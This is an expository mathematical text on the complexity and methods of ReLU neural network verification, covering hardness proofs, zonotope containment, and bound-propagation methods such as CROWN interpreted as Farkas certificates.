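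Deciding whether X contains a point where f is negative is a problem in NP. Such a point, called a counterexample, is a natural certificate because running the network on it confirms that f is negative there. But its coordinates can have arbitrarily many digits, so we also need to know that a short counterexample exists whenever there is one at all. Guy Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) that they gave no argument that a short counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange supply one using the activation pattern, which records which neurons are on at some counterexample. Given this pattern, a linear program finds a counterexample in the same cell. If a linear program with rational data has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so every unsafe network has a short counterexample.

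The verification question, "Is f nonnegative on all of X?", has the opposite answers, so it is in coNP. For a general network, the proofs of safety described so far need Farkas multipliers for every cell that meets X. The multipliers for one cell are short, but the number of cells can grow exponentially. Some networks have much shorter proofs. For example, |x₁| + … + |xₙ| has 2ⁿ cells, but one linear program is enough to prove that it is nonnegative. If every safe network had a short proof of some kind, NP and coNP would be equal, which few researchers believe.

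### Encoding logic in a network

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP. Sälzer and Lange show that finding a counterexample is NP-hard by translating 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

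(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause contains at least one true entry.

The network has one input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Two neurons per variable compute ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2) = |xᵢ − 1/2|, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only at 0 and 1. One neuron per clause computes the penalty ReLU(1 − sⱼ), where sⱼ is the sum of xᵢ for each plain variable in clause j and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

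Sälzer and Lange ask whether the distances minus the penalties can equal p/2, where p is the number of variables. Subtracting that expression from (p − 1)/2 turns this into a sign question about the margin function

f(x) = (p − 1)/2 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)).

At any assignment that satisfies the formula, f = −1/2. If no assignment satisfies it, f is at least 1/2 on the whole box. To prove this, we round every input of a point x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the total distance moved. Some clause is false after rounding, so before rounding its sum sⱼ was at most D (assuming that its three variables are different) and its penalty was at least 1 − D. The original inputs' distances from 1/2 add up to p/2 − D, so f(x) ≥ (p − 1)/2 − (p/2 − D) + (1 − D) = 1/2.

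For the formula above, p = 4 and the network has 11 hidden neurons.

| Input | Sum of distances from 1/2 | Sum of penalties | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0), which satisfies the formula | 2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0), which makes the first clause false | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is no assignment | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |

The original reduction by Katz and colleagues followed the same plan but had a faulty part. To force each input close to 0 or 1, it required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to be at most ε. But for ε ≤ 1/2, every x in [0, 1] meets this condition, including x = 1/2, where the sum is zero. Katz and colleagues later published their own correction. Sälzer and Lange prove a stronger result than the original claim, since their network needs only one hidden layer and one output. In another version with more layers, all weights and biases take only three values: zero,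 one positive number and one negative number.

The corners of the box play a large part in this reduction, so one might hope that small or rounded regions are easier. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that they are not. They start from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights wᵢⱼ, which corresponds to the margin function

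f(x) = −Σ wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges. If x is 1 on a set of nodes and 0 elsewhere, −f(x) is the total weight of the edges leaving the set. The function f is negative somewhere exactly when some set has a positive total, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete. Moreover, f(tx) = t·f(x) for t ≥ 0, so if f is negative anywhere, it is negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. By shifting the network, Froese, Grillo and Skutella show that verification is coNP-hard on any fixed region with an interior, however small.

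### How many cells can there be?

Let d now be the number of inputs, n the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer, and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer, so ℓ − 1 of them are hidden. The neurons of the first layer switch along at most n hyperplanes, so the count used for lattice networks gives at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) cells. For fixed d, this is O(nᵈ), meaning at most a constant times nᵈ. Each further hidden layer divides every cell in the same way and multiplies the bound by the same factor, so the total is O(n^((ℓ−1)d)).

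For layers of 100 neurons, multiplying the exact sums gives these upper bounds.

| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10³⁹ |

Real networks can have fewer cells than the bound allows, though not always far fewer. The trained 64-neuron networks that Wei and colleagues examined had about a third of that number with two inputs and about a quarter with five.

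*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the cells layer by layer and solves linear programs on each. Its running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits that describe the network and the region. This is polynomial when the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed. With two inputs and one hidden layer, for instance, the number of cells grows only like n². The hardness above therefore depends on letting the number of inputs grow.

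### Can the dimension leave the exponent?

Polynomial time for every fixed d is a weak guarantee if the exponent of N grows with d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if an algorithm solves it in time g(d)·Nᶜ, where g can be any function but c does not depend on d. For example, when N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ·N² is about a billion, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist for the sign question. There had been some reason to hope for one, because Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found an algorithm of this kind for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever gives two different inputs the same output.

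They study positivity, the problem of deciding whether f(x) > 0 for at least one x in the whole input space. This is the search for a counterexample with the sign reversed. Negating the output weights and bias turns f into −f, and −f ≥ 0 holds everywhere exactly when there is no x with f(x) > 0.

Their main theorem is that positivity for networks with ℓ layers is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension, for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2. The class W[t] contains problems that reduce to deciding whether a logical circuit can output "true" with exactly k inputs switched on, where k is the parameter. Any path through the circuit can include at most t gates with more than two inputs. A fixed-parameter algorithm for a W[t]-hard problem would give one for every problem in W[t], which researchers consider very unlikely even for t = 1.

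The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The problem, which is W[1]-hard in k, is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, however many nodes there are. Each node gets a whole number as its label, and an input selects a node by taking the value of its label. Three neurons can produce a narrow spike of height 1, and the network adds up two kinds of spikes:

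- for each node, a spike where the input for its colour equals its label;
- for each edge, a spike where the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of its two labels.

A single layer can only detect an edge from the sum of its two node labels, so every pair of labels must have a different sum. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work. We could give 1 and 2 to the red nodes, 4 and 8 to the green, and 13 and 21 to the blue. At the input (1, 8, 13), the three node spikes contribute 3. If all three edges between these nodes exist, their spikes at 9, 14 and 21 contribute 3 more, for a total of 6. If the graph has no triple of connected nodes with one of each colour, at least one spike is missing at every input, and the total never exceeds 5. Subtracting 5 therefore gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when such a triple exists. In deeper networks, the extra layers simulate alternating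 layers of "and" and "or" gates, which is why hardness rises with depth.

Since the network has as many inputs as the graph has colours, a lower bound on the time for the graph problem carries over to the network problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is that no algorithm solves 3SAT with p variables in time 2^(o(p)), where o(p) is any function that grows more slowly than p. Froese and colleagues show that under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides positivity in time g(d)·N^(o(d)) for any fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2. This rules out an exponent like √d, and in this sense enumerating the cells is essentially optimal. Whether a smaller constant in the exponent is possible, giving time O(n^(cd)) with c < 1, remains an open question.

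If depth is unlimited, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, because the digits of one number can encode many choices and successive layers can extract them. Estimating the maximum over a polyhedron to within any constant factor is also W[ℓ−1]-hard for networks with at least one hidden layer, since even a rough estimate would show whether the maximum is positive. A fast method for bounding f therefore cannot guarantee constant-factor accuracy on every network unless the complexity assumptions behind these results are wrong.

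### Two-layer networks and zonotopes

For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the sign question has an exact geometric counterpart. Since a·ReLU(t) = ReLU(at) for a > 0, we can scale the neurons so that every output weight is 1 or −1:

f(x) = Σ ReLU(uᵢᵀx) − Σ ReLU(vⱼᵀx).

The zonotope with generators u₁, …, u_r is the set of all sums t₁u₁ + … + t_r u_r with every tᵢ between 0 and 1. Let Z⁺ be the zonotope with generators uᵢ and Z⁻ the one with generators vⱼ. For a given x, the largest value of xᵀy over y in Z⁺ is Σ ReLU(uᵢᵀx), because the best choice is tᵢ = 1 when uᵢᵀx is positive and tᵢ = 0 otherwise. So f(x) measures how much farther Z⁺ reaches than Z⁻ in the direction x, and f is nonnegative everywhere exactly when Z⁻ lies inside Z⁺. If some point of Z⁻ lies outside Z⁺, a plane separates that point from Z⁺, and f is negative in the direction perpendicular to the plane and pointing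 away from Z⁺.

For example, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is nonnegative everywhere. Here Z⁺ is the unit square and Z⁻ is its diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we replace the last neuron with ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), the segment ends at (1, 2), outside the square, and f(0, 1) = 1 − 2 = −1.

Froese and colleagues' hardness result holds for one hidden layer even without biases, so it also applies to zonotopes. Deciding whether one zonotope is not contained in another is W[1]-hard when parameterised by the dimension d. The direct method, checking every vertex of the inner zonotope, takes about n^(d−1) linear programs for n generators.

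### A Farkas test that can miss a true containment

If the outer set is a polyhedron given by its inequalities, Farkas' lemma decides containment exactly, with one set of multipliers per inequality. But a zonotope with few generators can have exponentially many faces, so writing down its inequalities may be impractical. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) avoids writing them down by using a single linear program of moderate size.

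For zonotopes centred at the origin, let the inner one consist of the points Vα with every |αⱼ| ≤ 1 and the outer one of the points Uβ with every |βᵢ| ≤ 1. The program looks for a matrix Γ with

V = UΓ and Σⱼ |Γᵢⱼ| ≤ 1 for every row i.

If Γ exists, every inner point Vα equals Uβ with β = Γα, and no entry of β exceeds 1 in absolute value, which proves containment. Containment only requires that each α have some suitable β, but the program requires one linear rule that works for all α. Sadraddini and Tedrake use Farkas' lemma to turn this stronger requirement into linear constraints exactly, so the program can miss a true containment only because it requires a single rule.

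In terms of networks, the program tries to prove Σ|uᵢᵀx| ≥ Σ|vⱼᵀx| by writing each vⱼ as a combination of the uᵢ and applying the triangle inequality. Hlawka's inequality shows how this can fail:

|x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| + |x₁ + x₂ + x₃| ≥ |x₁ + x₂| + |x₂ + x₃| + |x₁ + x₃|.

The inequality holds for all real numbers. Two of the three numbers, say x₁ and x₂, have the same sign, or at least one of them is zero, so |x₁ + x₂| equals |x₁| + |x₂| and these terms cancel. The rest follows from the convexity of the absolute value. The left side minus the right is therefore a ReLU network with three inputs and 14 hidden neurons whose output is never negative.

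The linear program cannot prove this. To write (1, 1, 0) in terms of the four outer generators with weight s on (1, 1, 1), we need weight 1 − s on each of the first two unit vectors and −s on the third. The absolute values of these weights add up to 2|s| + 2|1 − s|, which is at least 2 for every s. By symmetry, the three inner generators need at least 6 in total, but the four rows of Γ allow only 4. The program succeeds only after we shrink the inner zonotope to two-thirds of its size.

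Such large losses seem to be rare in random examples. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions and compared the largest inner zonotope the program could certify with the largest that fits. The loss was below 1 per cent in nearly 98 per cent of cases and never more than 10 per cent. They found no failure in two dimensions, and the three-dimensional failure they report disappears when the inner zonotope shrinks by 0.85 per cent. But random tests can miss bad cases such as Hlawka's inequality, where the loss is 33 per cent.

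Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, later proved a limit on the error of this program, which Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, give as a factor of order √n for n generators. Eisenbrand and colleagues' randomised algorithm improves the factor to order √(d/log d), and no polynomial-time method that only tests whether individual points lie in the outer set can do better. For a network, their algorithm either finds a counterexample or reports that f would be nonnegative if the negative output weights were smaller by that factor. This report has a small probability of being wrong, which the user can choose.

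### Trained networks and small regions

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, no algorithm is fast on every network, but the hard networks in the proofs were constructed to encode formulas and graphs rather than trained on data. Most trained networks may be much easier. Froese and colleagues point out that small, sparse weights do not guarantee this, because their hard networks with one hidden layer have them. They do not know of a natural condition that would keep the number of cells small, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy one.

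A small region X can make a particular question easier. If bounds show that a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout X, the neuron is stable, and we can replace its ReLU with zero or with its input. Only the unstable neurons still have two possible states. If 12 of 1,000 neurons are unstable, at most 2^12 = 4,096 patterns remain, so we can settle the question by solving at most 4,096 linear programs.

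Using a small region does not reduce the work in this way in the proof by Froese, Grillo and Skutella. They centre the region on a point where the input to every hidden neuron is exactly zero, so every neuron that depends on x stays unstable however small the region is. A photograph is unlikely to make all these inputs zero at once. But the number of unstable neurons usually grows with the size of the region, and a neuron also counts as unstable when the available bounds are too loose to show that the sign of its input is fixed.

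## What do bound-propagation methods compute, and how is that related to Farkas' lemma?

Bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin function f over the input region X. It passes bounds through the network layer by layer without dividing X into cells, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of cells. Like other incomplete methods, it may return "unknown". The same calculation gives the bounds used to identify stable neurons. Each bound has a Farkas certificate for a relaxed network, in which an unstable neuron may output more than the true ReLU value.

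### Interval bounds

The simplest method keeps one interval per neuron. Suppose every entry of hₗ₋₁ lies between the matching entries of two vectors p and q. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and let W⁻ = W − W⁺. Then zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ lies between

Lₗ = Wₗ⁺p + Wₗ⁻q + bₗ and Uₗ = Wₗ⁺q + Wₗ⁻p + bₗ,

because a negative weight makes its smallest contribution when its input is largest. ReLU never decreases, so hₗ lies between ReLU(Lₗ) and ReLU(Uₗ), and the next layer can start from there. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe this as the fastest and loosest of the common methods.

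In the ramp example, let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1/2), so that f = 1/8 + h₁ − h₂. On X = [−1, 1], the neurons' inputs lie in [−1, 1] and [−3/2, 1/2], so h₁ is in [0, 1] and h₂ is in [0, 1/2]. The lower bound on f is therefore 1/8 + 0 − 1/2 = −3/8. No input attains this bound, because h₁ = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and h₂ = 1/2 requires x = 1. The bound is loose because the intervals do not capture how the two neurons jointly depend on x.

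This loss compounds in deep networks. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, applied interval bounds to a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. Over a small box of inputs, one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the interval method gave bounds of −11.68 and 13.47.

Dependencies can also get lost before the first layer. Le and colleagues bound the error of a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An imperfect receiver rotates all the symbols by the same unknown angle, but if each symbol gets its own interval, the region also includes signals whose symbols are rotated by different angles. Le and colleagues therefore put the rotation in front of the network as a linear layer whose only uncertain inputs are the rotation's two coordinates. For their largest model, this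 lowered the median bound on the error from 0.46 to 0.27.

### The triangle relaxation

To keep track of dependencies, we need linear inequalities that connect each neuron's output h to its input z. Suppose we know that L ≤ z ≤ U. A stable neuron already has a linear formula, h = z or h = 0. For an unstable one, L < 0 < U, and its graph runs from (L, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (U, U). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle with these three corners, and the triangle contains the graph, so it is the smallest such set. It is described by

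h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ s(z − L), where s = U/(U − L).

The triangle has area |L|U/2, so tighter bounds on z make it smaller. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding result for other activation functions. They also show that when a layer's inputs range over a box, treating its neurons separately still gives the smallest convex set for that layer considered alone.

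If we replace every unstable ReLU with its triangle, the sign question becomes a linear program, the relaxed program:

minimise rᵀhₘ + r₀ subject to x in X, h₀ = x, zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ for every layer, the three triangle inequalities for every unstable neuron, and h = z or h = 0 for every stable one.

The values that the network actually computes satisfy all these constraints. The program's minimum is therefore at most the true minimum of f.

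For the ramp example, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. To make 1/8 + h₁ − h₂ small, we want h₁ low and h₂ high. For a given x, the best choices are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = (x + 1)/4, which leaves

1/8 + max(0, x) − (x + 1)/4.

The relaxed program's minimum is −1/8, at x = 0, where it sets h₂ = 1/4 although the real neuron outputs 0. The true minimum of f is 1/8, so even an exact solution of the relaxed program leaves the answer "unknown".

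### One pass backwards

The relaxed program has a variable for every neuron, and Wong and Kolter considered it impractical to solve such a program for each image and each rival class. A backward pass through the network gives a lower bound on the same minimum without a solver. The pass maintains an affine lower bound on f in terms of one layer's outputs and rewrites it in terms of the previous layer's outputs.

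It starts at the last hidden layer with aₘ = r and cₘ = r₀, so that f = aₘᵀhₘ + cₘ. For l = m, …, 1 it then takes two steps.

1. Replace each output h in layer l by a linear function of its input z. Let a be the coefficient of h in aₗ. If a ≥ 0, we need a lower bound on h and use h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If a < 0, we need an upper bound and use h ≤ s(z − L). The result is f ≥ vₗᵀzₗ + c′. The entry of vₗ for this neuron is αa or sa, and c′ is cₗ minus the sum of asL over the neurons with negative a.
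2. Substitute zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ. This gives aₗ₋₁ = Wₗᵀvₗ and cₗ₋₁ = c′ + vₗᵀbₗ.

For stable neurons, the first step uses h = z or h = 0, which is exact. After the first layer, we have f(x) ≥ a₀ᵀx + c₀ for every x in X. If X is a ball, the dual-norm formula gives the minimum of the right side.

This algorithm is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) uses the same kind of linear bounds.

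In the ramp example h₁ has coefficient 1 and h₂ has coefficient −1, so the pass uses h₁ ≥ αx and h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4. The result is

f(x) ≥ 1/8 + αx − (x + 1)/4 = (α − 1/4)x − 1/8.

On [−1, 1] the right side is at least −1/8 − |α − 1/4|. This bound is −3/8 for α = 0 and −7/8 for α = 1, and is largest at α = 1/4, where it equals −1/8. The terms αx and −x/4 come from different neurons, but they can cancel because the pass adds them before minimising over x. Interval arithmetic takes the worst case at each neuron separately, so the terms cannot cancel.

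When this method returns "unknown", it can still prove f ≥ 0 on part of the region, because a₀ᵀx + c₀ is a lower bound at every point. With α = 0, the bound is −x/4 − 1/8, which proves f ≥ 0 for x ≤ −1/2. With α = 1, it is 3x/4 − 1/8, which proves f ≥ 0 for x ≥ 1/6. Two fast passes therefore confine any sign change to inputs between −1/2 and 1/6. The slope α = 1/4 gives the best bound for the whole interval, but that bound is −1/8 everywhere, so it doesn't prove f ≥ 0 at any point.

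### The backward pass as a Farkas certificate

Each replacement in the backward pass drops a term that the triangle inequalities guarantee to be nonnegative. For a neuron whose output has coefficient a ≥ 0, we can write

ah = a(1 − α)·h + aα·(h − z) + aα·z.

The pass keeps aαz and drops the first two terms. They are the slacks of h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, multiplied by the nonnegative numbers a(1 − α) and aα. For a coefficient a < 0,

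ah = |a|·(s(z − L) − h) − |a|s(z − L),

and the pass drops the first term, which is |a| times the slack of the upper line. At the input, replacing a₀ᵀx by its minimum over a box drops a weighted sum of the box inequalities, again with nonnegative weights. After adding back everything the pass has dropped, we get

f = bound + a sum of multipliers times slacks,

which holds for all x, z and h that satisfy the layer equations. It is the same identity that underlies the affine form of Farkas' lemma. The equations zₗ = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ also have multipliers, which may have either sign, and these are the entries of the vectors vₗ.

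The coefficients of the backward pass are multipliers that form a feasible solution of the relaxed program's dual, and the bound is the dual objective's value at that solution. By weak duality, the bound cannot exceed the relaxed minimum. If the bound is nonnegative, the multipliers are a Farkas certificate that f ≥ 0 for the relaxed network, and therefore for the original one. The slope α is part of the certificate because it determines how to split the weight a between h ≥ z and h ≥ 0.

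The table gives the multipliers for three slopes in the ramp example.

| Inequality | α = 0 | α = 1/4 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ ≥ 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 |
| h₁ ≥ x | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ −1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lower bound on f | −3/8 | −1/8 | −7/8 |

The middle column corresponds to the identity

1/8 + h₁ − h₂ = (3/4)h₁ + (1/4)(h₁ − x) + ((x + 1)/4 − h₂) − 1/8.

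The α = 0 column is the interval bound in another form. Interval propagation uses h₂ ≤ 1/2, which is the sum of h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/4 and one quarter of x ≤ 1. So interval bounds are also Farkas certificates, though they are usually weak.

α is also one of the averaging weights from convex networks. For each x, the relaxed program's smallest value is the larger of −x/4 − 1/8 and 3x/4 − 1/8. Averaging these two functions with weights 3/4 and 1/4, respectively, gives the constant −1/8.

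Wong and Kolter discovered the link by writing out the dual of the linear program. They found that they could compute a feasible solution of it with a network much like the one that computes gradients in training. Salman and colleagues then showed that methods others had derived by propagating linear bounds, such as CROWN, also produce feasible solutions of this dual. The methods differ mainly in how they choose α.

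A certificate of this kind covers all cells of the network at once. If we raise the ramp example by 1/8, to 1/4 + h₁ − h₂, the slope α = 1/4 gives the bound 0, so a single set of multipliers proves that the function is nonnegative. This single certificate exists only if the relaxed minimum is nonnegative, whereas the pattern-by-pattern test is exact but needs four certificates.

### Choosing the slopes

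Any slope α between 0 and 1 for each lower line gives a valid bound, so early methods set the slopes by a simple rule. Wong and Kolter's method and Fast-Lin both use α = U/(U − L), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, chooses the lower line that leaves the smallest area between itself and the ReLU graph. That area is αL²/2 + (1 − α)U²/2, so CROWN uses α = 1 when U ≥ |L| and α = 0 otherwise.

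| Method | α for h₁ in the ramp example | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | – | −3/8 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter | 1/2 | −3/8 |
| CROWN | 1 | −7/8 |
| Best slope | 1/4 | −1/8 |

CROWN's rule gives the worst possible slope here. The input of h₁ ranges from −1 to 1, so the two areas are equal, and the rule breaks the tie by choosing a slope of 1. More generally, the effect of a neuron's slope on f depends on the other neurons as well as on the area at that neuron. The rule still helps on average. For a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons that classifies small photographs, Zhang and colleagues certified distances 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's.

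*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which treats the slopes as variables. The method computes how the bound changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes by a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and then resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. In the ramp example, the bound −1/8 − |α − 1/4| rises at rate 1 as α moves towards 1/4. Starting from α = 1 with steps of 0.1, the slope reaches 0.3 after seven steps and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3, where the bound is −0.175. Smaller steps can bring the bound as close to −1/8 as we like. Every intermediate slope gives a valid bound, so the method can stop at any time.

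With the ranges [L, U] fixed, the best slopes reach the minimum of the relaxed program exactly. A general dual solution could also put weight on both the upper line and a lower line of the same neuron, but this cannot improve the bound when propagation has computed L and U. Adding the two inequalities only restricts z to [L, U], which the inequalities of the earlier layers already imply.

With one hidden layer, the bound is a concave function of the slopes, so gradient steps of suitably decreasing size approach the optimum. In a deeper network, the bound contains products of slopes from different layers, and Xu and colleagues note that gradient steps are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

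The equivalence also no longer holds when a solver splits the problem into cases and adds a constraint such as z ≥ 0 to one of them. The earlier layers do not imply this constraint, and no choice of slope can make full use of it. β-CROWN, an extension described in a later section, gives each such constraint its own multiplier.

### Bounds on the intermediate layers

The triangles require a range [L, U] for every hidden neuron. The first layer's ranges follow directly from X. For a neuron in a later layer, we treat its input as the network's output and run a backward pass from it, once for the lower bound and once for the upper. Each layer's ranges determine the triangles for the layers after it. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues call this recursive procedure the simplest and tightest way to obtain the ranges.

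Loose ranges can spoil a proof even if the final linear program is solved exactly. Consider a network with a second hidden layer of one neuron,

F(x) = 1/8 − ReLU(z), where z = h₂ − h₁ − 1/4.

Here z is minus the raised ramp function, so it is never positive on [−1, 1] and F equals 1/8 there. Interval arithmetic gives only −5/4 ≤ z ≤ 1/4, so the new neuron is treated as unstable, and the line (z + 5/4)/6 bounds its output from above. In the relaxed program z can be as large as 0, so the neuron can output 5/24 and the lower bound on F is 1/8 − 5/24 = −1/12. No multipliers can improve this bound while the interval bounds on z stay fixed.

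With linear bounds, the upper bound on z is |α − 1/4|, where α is the slope for h₁. At α = 1/4 this bound is zero, so the new neuron is always off and F ≥ 1/8. Any α between 1/8 and 3/8 is enough to prove F ≥ 0, because it bounds the neuron's output by 1/8.

Xu and colleagues use this effect by having the gradient steps improve the intermediate ranges and the final bound together. A linear programming solver cannot do the same in one program, because the constraints would no longer be linear if L and U were variables. In an example they plot, the relaxed program with its initial ranges gave a much better bound than propagation with unoptimised slopes, but propagation overtook it within 200 gradient steps. A new linear program built from the improved ranges then gave a slightly better bound than propagation, as duality requires if the slopes are not quite optimal.

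The strongest bound of this type comes from solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then the final program. No choice of slopes can give a stronger bound, because a smaller range gives a smaller triangle and so, by induction over the layers, every range that propagation finds contains the range from the linear programs. Salman and colleagues computed these bounds for networks that classify digits and small photographs. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

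### Why it is fast

A backward pass for one output multiplies a vector by each weight matrix once and scales its entries in between. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. The intermediate ranges take more computation because every hidden neuron needs its own passes. A computer can run the passes for a whole layer together as matrix products. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total time at order m²n³. With 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the lower and upper bounds each take 45 products of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. That is about 9 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in total, which a current GPU completes in well under a second. Each gradient step in α-CROWN repeats a calculation of this size if it updates all the ranges.

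Solving a linear program takes many steps that depend on one another, so it is poorly suited to a GPU. Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program. The advantage grows when there are many regions to check, because the same matrix products can handle a batch of them. Li and colleagues describe processing tens of thousands of subregions at once.

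The calculation is also differentiable, so a network can be trained to improve its bounds. Wong and Kolter did this for a digit classifier, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The bounds proved that no such attack could raise the error rate on the test images above 5.82 per cent, and PGD raised it to 4.11 per cent. For a network of the same design with ordinary training, PGD raised the error rate to 81.68 per cent and the bounds certified no images. Propagation is equally fast for both networks, but how much it proves depends heavily on the network.

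### Current practice

The verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition, and in the report by Ladner and colleagues its developers still list joint optimisation of intermediate and final bounds among its main techniques. Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure for control problems. The first step is a PGD search for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the verifier runs bound propagation once over the whole region. It divides the region only if that bound is inconclusive, and then reuses the intermediate ranges it has already computed.

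The software now covers much more than layers of ReLUs. In a network with shortcut connections, the backward pass adds the coefficients that reach a neuron along different paths. Other operations need only a linear lower and upper bound on a known range. For a product xy with x ≥ p and y ≥ q, for example, multiplying out (x − p)(y − q) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≥ qx + py − pq.

Upper limits on x and y give a second lower bound in the same way, and any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. The weights play the same role as α does for a ReLU. The same backward pass can therefore handle the Lyapunov conditions from control even when the system model multiplies two variables.

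## Why do convex relaxations miss the exact answer?

Convex relaxations miss the exact answer because they allow combinations of neuron values that no input can produce. In the ramp example, the triangle relaxation reaches its lower bound of −1/8 at x = 0, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/4. No input produces this pair in the real network, because h₂ is positive only when x > 1/2, and h₁ is then larger than 1/2.

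### What separate relaxations lose

Every point in a neuron's triangle is a weighted average of points on the neuron's graph. At x = 0, h₂ = 1/4 is the average of the second neuron's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1 (0 and 1/2), while h₁ = 0 is the first neuron's actual output at x = 0. In the relaxed program, the two neurons must have the same average input, but the averages can be taken over different inputs. If h₁ were also averaged over −1 and 1, it would equal 1/2, and f would be 3/8, the average of f(−1) and f(1).

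A joint relaxation closes this loophole. It uses the smallest convex set that contains every triple (x, h₁, h₂) the network can produce. Since f is affine in h₁ and h₂, averaging triples cannot lower its minimum, so the bound is exact. The ramp example needs only one inequality from the joint set, h₂ ≤ h₁, which holds because x − 1/2 is always less than x. The identity

f = 1·(h₁ − h₂) + 1/8

is then a Farkas certificate with a single multiplier.

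The same argument works for every network with one hidden layer. But the sign question is already hard for such networks, so we cannot expect to find the necessary inequalities quickly in general.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses an even simpler example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). This function is zero everywhere, but if two separate neurons compute the two terms, the triangle relaxations on [−1, 1] give bounds of −1/2 and 1/2.

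### The single-neuron barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues used their linear programs for every hidden neuron to find out how much choosing better slopes could help. They called the remaining gap the "convex relaxation barrier".

The table shows their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns relate to the share of test images that the network can misclassify after some allowed change. Mixed-integer programming gave the true share, or a range where it reached the time limit of one hour per image.

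| Training | Largest change per pixel | Error on unaltered images | True share | Upper bound, best triangles | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter's backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
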